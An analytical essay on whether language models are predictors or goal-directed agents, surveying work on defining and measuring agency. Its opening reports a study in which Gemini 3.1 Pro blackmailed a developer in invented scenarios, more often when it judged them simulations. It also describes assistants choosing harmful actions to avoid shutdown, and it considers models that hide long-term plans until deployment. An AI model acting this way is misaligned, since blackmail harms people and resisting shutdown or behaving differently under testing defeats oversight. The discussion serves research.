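*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay on language models as agents, discusses a related result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind researchers put the model in invented situations where it could behave unethically, for example by blackmailing a developer. The model often wrote that the situation looked artificial and then behaved unethically anyway. It behaved unethically more often when it described the situation as a puzzle or a simulation, and avoided doing so when it described the situation as a trap.

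The essay takes this as evidence of prediction, because a system with a fixed preference about blackmail should act on it in every setting, whereas a predictor infers what kind of story it is in and continues it. The results fit another explanation too. Gemini might have had a stable aim of doing no harm and inferred that nobody in a simulation could be harmed, much as a person who would never rob a bank may rob one in a board game. The researchers also used another language model to sort Gemini's descriptions into categories, which adds a possible source of error.

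The essay also cites an experiment in which assistants with an assigned goal had to choose between taking a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the assistants' identity in their instructions affected their choices about as much as changing the goal did. This is easier to explain if the model was predicting how a character with that identity would behave, although people's choices also depend on the role they have been asked to fill.

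### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper explains that a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, even though it blocks the pipe as well as any device built for the purpose, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to make a profit does fit the definition, because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price.

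The main example is a mouse on a row of three squares, starting in the middle. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, but the floor is icy, so the mouse slides the wrong way 25% of the time. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right and 0.30 if it heads left. The experimenters then make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, which makes heading left the better choice. If the mouse learns this over many trials and starts heading left, it passes the test. It needs the trials because even a clever mouse can't respond to a change it doesn't know about.

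A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching on the device it controls in a cold room even if someone had replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most systems trained on rewards the same way. A chess program that no longer learns would keep playing its old moves if the rules changed, so by this definition it is a policy but not an agent. The program together with its training is an agent.

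The same test applies to a weather model. Suppose an engineer installs a sprinkler that wets the rain gauge whenever the model gives rain a chance of 50% or more. The trained model will keep issuing the same forecasts, so it fails the test, as the thermostat does. If the engineer retrains it on the new records, it will forecast nearly 100% on days when it used to forecast 60%, because the gauge was always wet on those days. But on days when it used to forecast 20%, it will still forecast 20%. A system that chose its forecasts to get a good score would forecast 100% on those days too, because the sprinkler would then make the forecast correct.

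The weather model and its training do count as an agent in another respect, because a different scoring rule would have led to different forecasts. Kenton and colleagues get a similar result for a common design in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to estimate how well they will turn out. Their method labels the outputs of both networks as decisions, with different objectives. So to tell a predictor from a system that steers the world, we have to ask whether it adapts to changes in how it is scored or to changes in what its outputs do, since adaptation alone doesn't distinguish them.

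A system built on predictions can still pursue a goal. Kenton and colleagues consider a website that recommends articles to maximize the number of clicks predicted by a model of the user. Other researchers had argued that such a website would have no incentive to influence users' opinions, because it isn't rewarded for actual clicks. But if engineers built the user model from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations, a change in how articles influence people would change the predicted clicks, and so the recommendations. Because the recommendations would adapt in this way, the website would be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way by Kenton and colleagues' test.

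Chatbots are easier to test than mice because a tester can tell them what has changed. Suppose a chatbot that manages files usually runs the command "archive" to keep a document safe. The tester says that "archive" now deletes documents, and the chatbot chooses a different command. This shows that its behaviour depends on what its actions do. But a model that only predicts what a careful assistant would do should also choose a different command.

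### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying something has goals when this helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number by comparing how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour with how well chance does.

In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80% of the time. The observer considers mice of every level of skill that might want cheese, from one that moves at random to one that never makes a mistake. If getting the cheese has a value of 1 and missing it a value of −1, the probability that such a mouse goes towards the cheese is

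exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)),

where β measures how reliably it pursues the cheese. The best match for this mouse is β = ln 2, which gives 80%. Predicting its moves with that probability has an average log loss of

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50,

compared with 0.69 for guessing at random. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would get the maximum of 0.69. A mouse that always avoided it would get the same score, because the measure shows only that its success or failure is unlikely to be an accident.

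The measure is zero for any goal the system can't affect, so an ordinary weather model isn't goal-directed towards rain. It also falls as a goal becomes easier to reach. In a simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four in each direction. The best policies then scored lower for the goal of reaching the area, because more ways of moving would have got there. But the score stayed high when the researchers searched for the goal that best explained the moves, because those policies always headed for the nearest target squares.

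Such a search can succeed too easily, because any system that always gives the same output in the same situation perfectly matches the goal of giving exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. A tester has to choose an effect beyond the text, such as whether a customer buys something, and might choose the wrong one. The method also requires trying different policies in the system's surroundings, so records of past behaviour aren't enough.

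Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One objection is that goals can be described in too many ways. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Another is that the calculations soon become impractical when each agent's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking. If two mice are competing for the same cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Looking inside a network wouldn't solve the first problem, because researchers would still have to decide which goal an internal pattern stood for.

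These objections show that a measurement needs a stated goal, just as a forecast's score needs a stated target, but not that the result is arbitrary once the goal is stated. Experimenters could replace the cheese with other food and see whether "wants cheese" or "wants to stop being hungry" better predicts what the mouse does. The objections are stronger against using a single number for how goal-directed a system is in general.

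Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested language models with goals stated in their instructions. They wanted to separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability, so they defined goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the system's abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had estimated every block that accurately. The model's score is its improvement over random towers divided by the simulated improvement. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's own 16.5,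 the score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 didn't make full use of their abilities. They often took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. These models are well behind today's, so the scores may be out of date.

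The results also have more than one explanation. The model might have been trying to build a tall tower and been careless, or it might have been predicting how people do such tasks and measured each block once because most people would. The second explanation would resemble the card game, where the model played worse than it could because it was imitating its data. Even a high score wouldn't show that the model was pursuing a goal, because the model could get one by accurately predicting a very diligent builder.

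### Whether a very good predictor has to plan

All these tests assume that predicting and pursuing a goal are different enough to tell apart. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two can't be cleanly separated in real systems, even though they can be scored separately. Someone who wants to predict a physical process well may have to design an experiment, build the apparatus, and change the plan on finding that it needs stronger magnets. Even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering toward a goal. They conclude that people can't make a superhumanly capable system trustworthy by building one that only predicts.

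The argument clearly holds for predictors that gather their own evidence. The forecasting model that chose its own search terms was already acting in order to predict, and a more capable one might run experiments. The argument applies less clearly to a network that receives a text and immediately returns probabilities for the next word. Such a network may need to choose the steps of a long calculation, but that is different from choosing what happens in the world.

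Critics of the argument reply that a model fitted to past data gains nothing from trying to influence that data. If part of a network made a worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict, training would penalise the error with no offsetting benefit, and so would tend to remove that part.

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a system with long-term plans needn't make worse predictions during training. It might predict as well as it can until people start using it, and only then try to influence them. Training wouldn't remove such a system, because its outputs during training would match an honest predictor's. Planning is also useful for so many problems that training on hard enough predictions might favour systems that plan.

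The critics' best response is that this shows such a system could survive training, but not that training would produce one. A network that predicted well in training and printed nonsense afterwards would survive just as well, yet nobody expects training to produce one. A planning system would also have to develop gradually. Early versions would sometimes mistake training for real use and make worse predictions, and training would correct them.

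This seems a good reason not to expect hidden plans in a model trained only on fixed text, but it isn't a proof, and experiments on today's models can't settle what much stronger ones would do. The argument also gets weaker as a system takes more actions before it is scored. A next-word predictor is scored on its output immediately, but a system that has to find documents, question people and get past obstacles before it gives a forecast learns many ways of affecting the world, even if its final score depends only on accuracy.

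### Simulating an agent without being one

In *Simulators*, an influential essay on language models, the pseudonymous writer janus argues that a predictor can produce the behaviour of agents without being an agent. Janus compares such a model to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a mouse looking for cheese but don't share the mouse's goal. The essay calls a model trained to predict text a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. A character may plan, argue and pursue a goal, but the same model will just as readily write an opponent with the opposite goal, or end the scene so that both disappear.

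According to janus, a predictive model can simulate agents with any goal and any level of competence up to the limit of its own abilities. This is why a strong model can play badly when its data come from weak players, as in the card game.

janus disagrees with people who describe such a model as an agent whose only goal is to play roles well. janus argues that an agent with that goal should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Ordinary training on fixed text doesn't reward any of this. janus therefore sees the role-player as an extra hypothesis without evidence, like an agent behind the laws of physics who wants to apply them correctly.

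The case for treating a language model as a predictor is strongest for base models, because post-training rewards the model's own outputs and makes some characters much more likely than others. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* suggests that language models remain predictors "all the way down" but come to resemble agents when software carries out what they write. On this view, an action is something that becomes more likely because the system believes it will happen. For example, if a model predicts that it will send an email, the software sends it.

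This is close to Velleman's view of intentions and has the same difficulty, since a prediction that the model wouldn't send the email would also have come true. The essay answers that training gives models lasting biases towards some beliefs, though it describes its account of these biases and of long-term goals as still incomplete.

Whoever has to prevent another such email needs to know whether a simulated character or an agent wrote it, even though this makes no difference to the person who receives it. If the goal belongs to a character, a different prompt may be enough to replace that character. If the system keeps pursuing the same goal when testers change its role, instructions and the examples in its prompt, they have better reason to think the goal belongs to the system itself and that they will have to retrain it.
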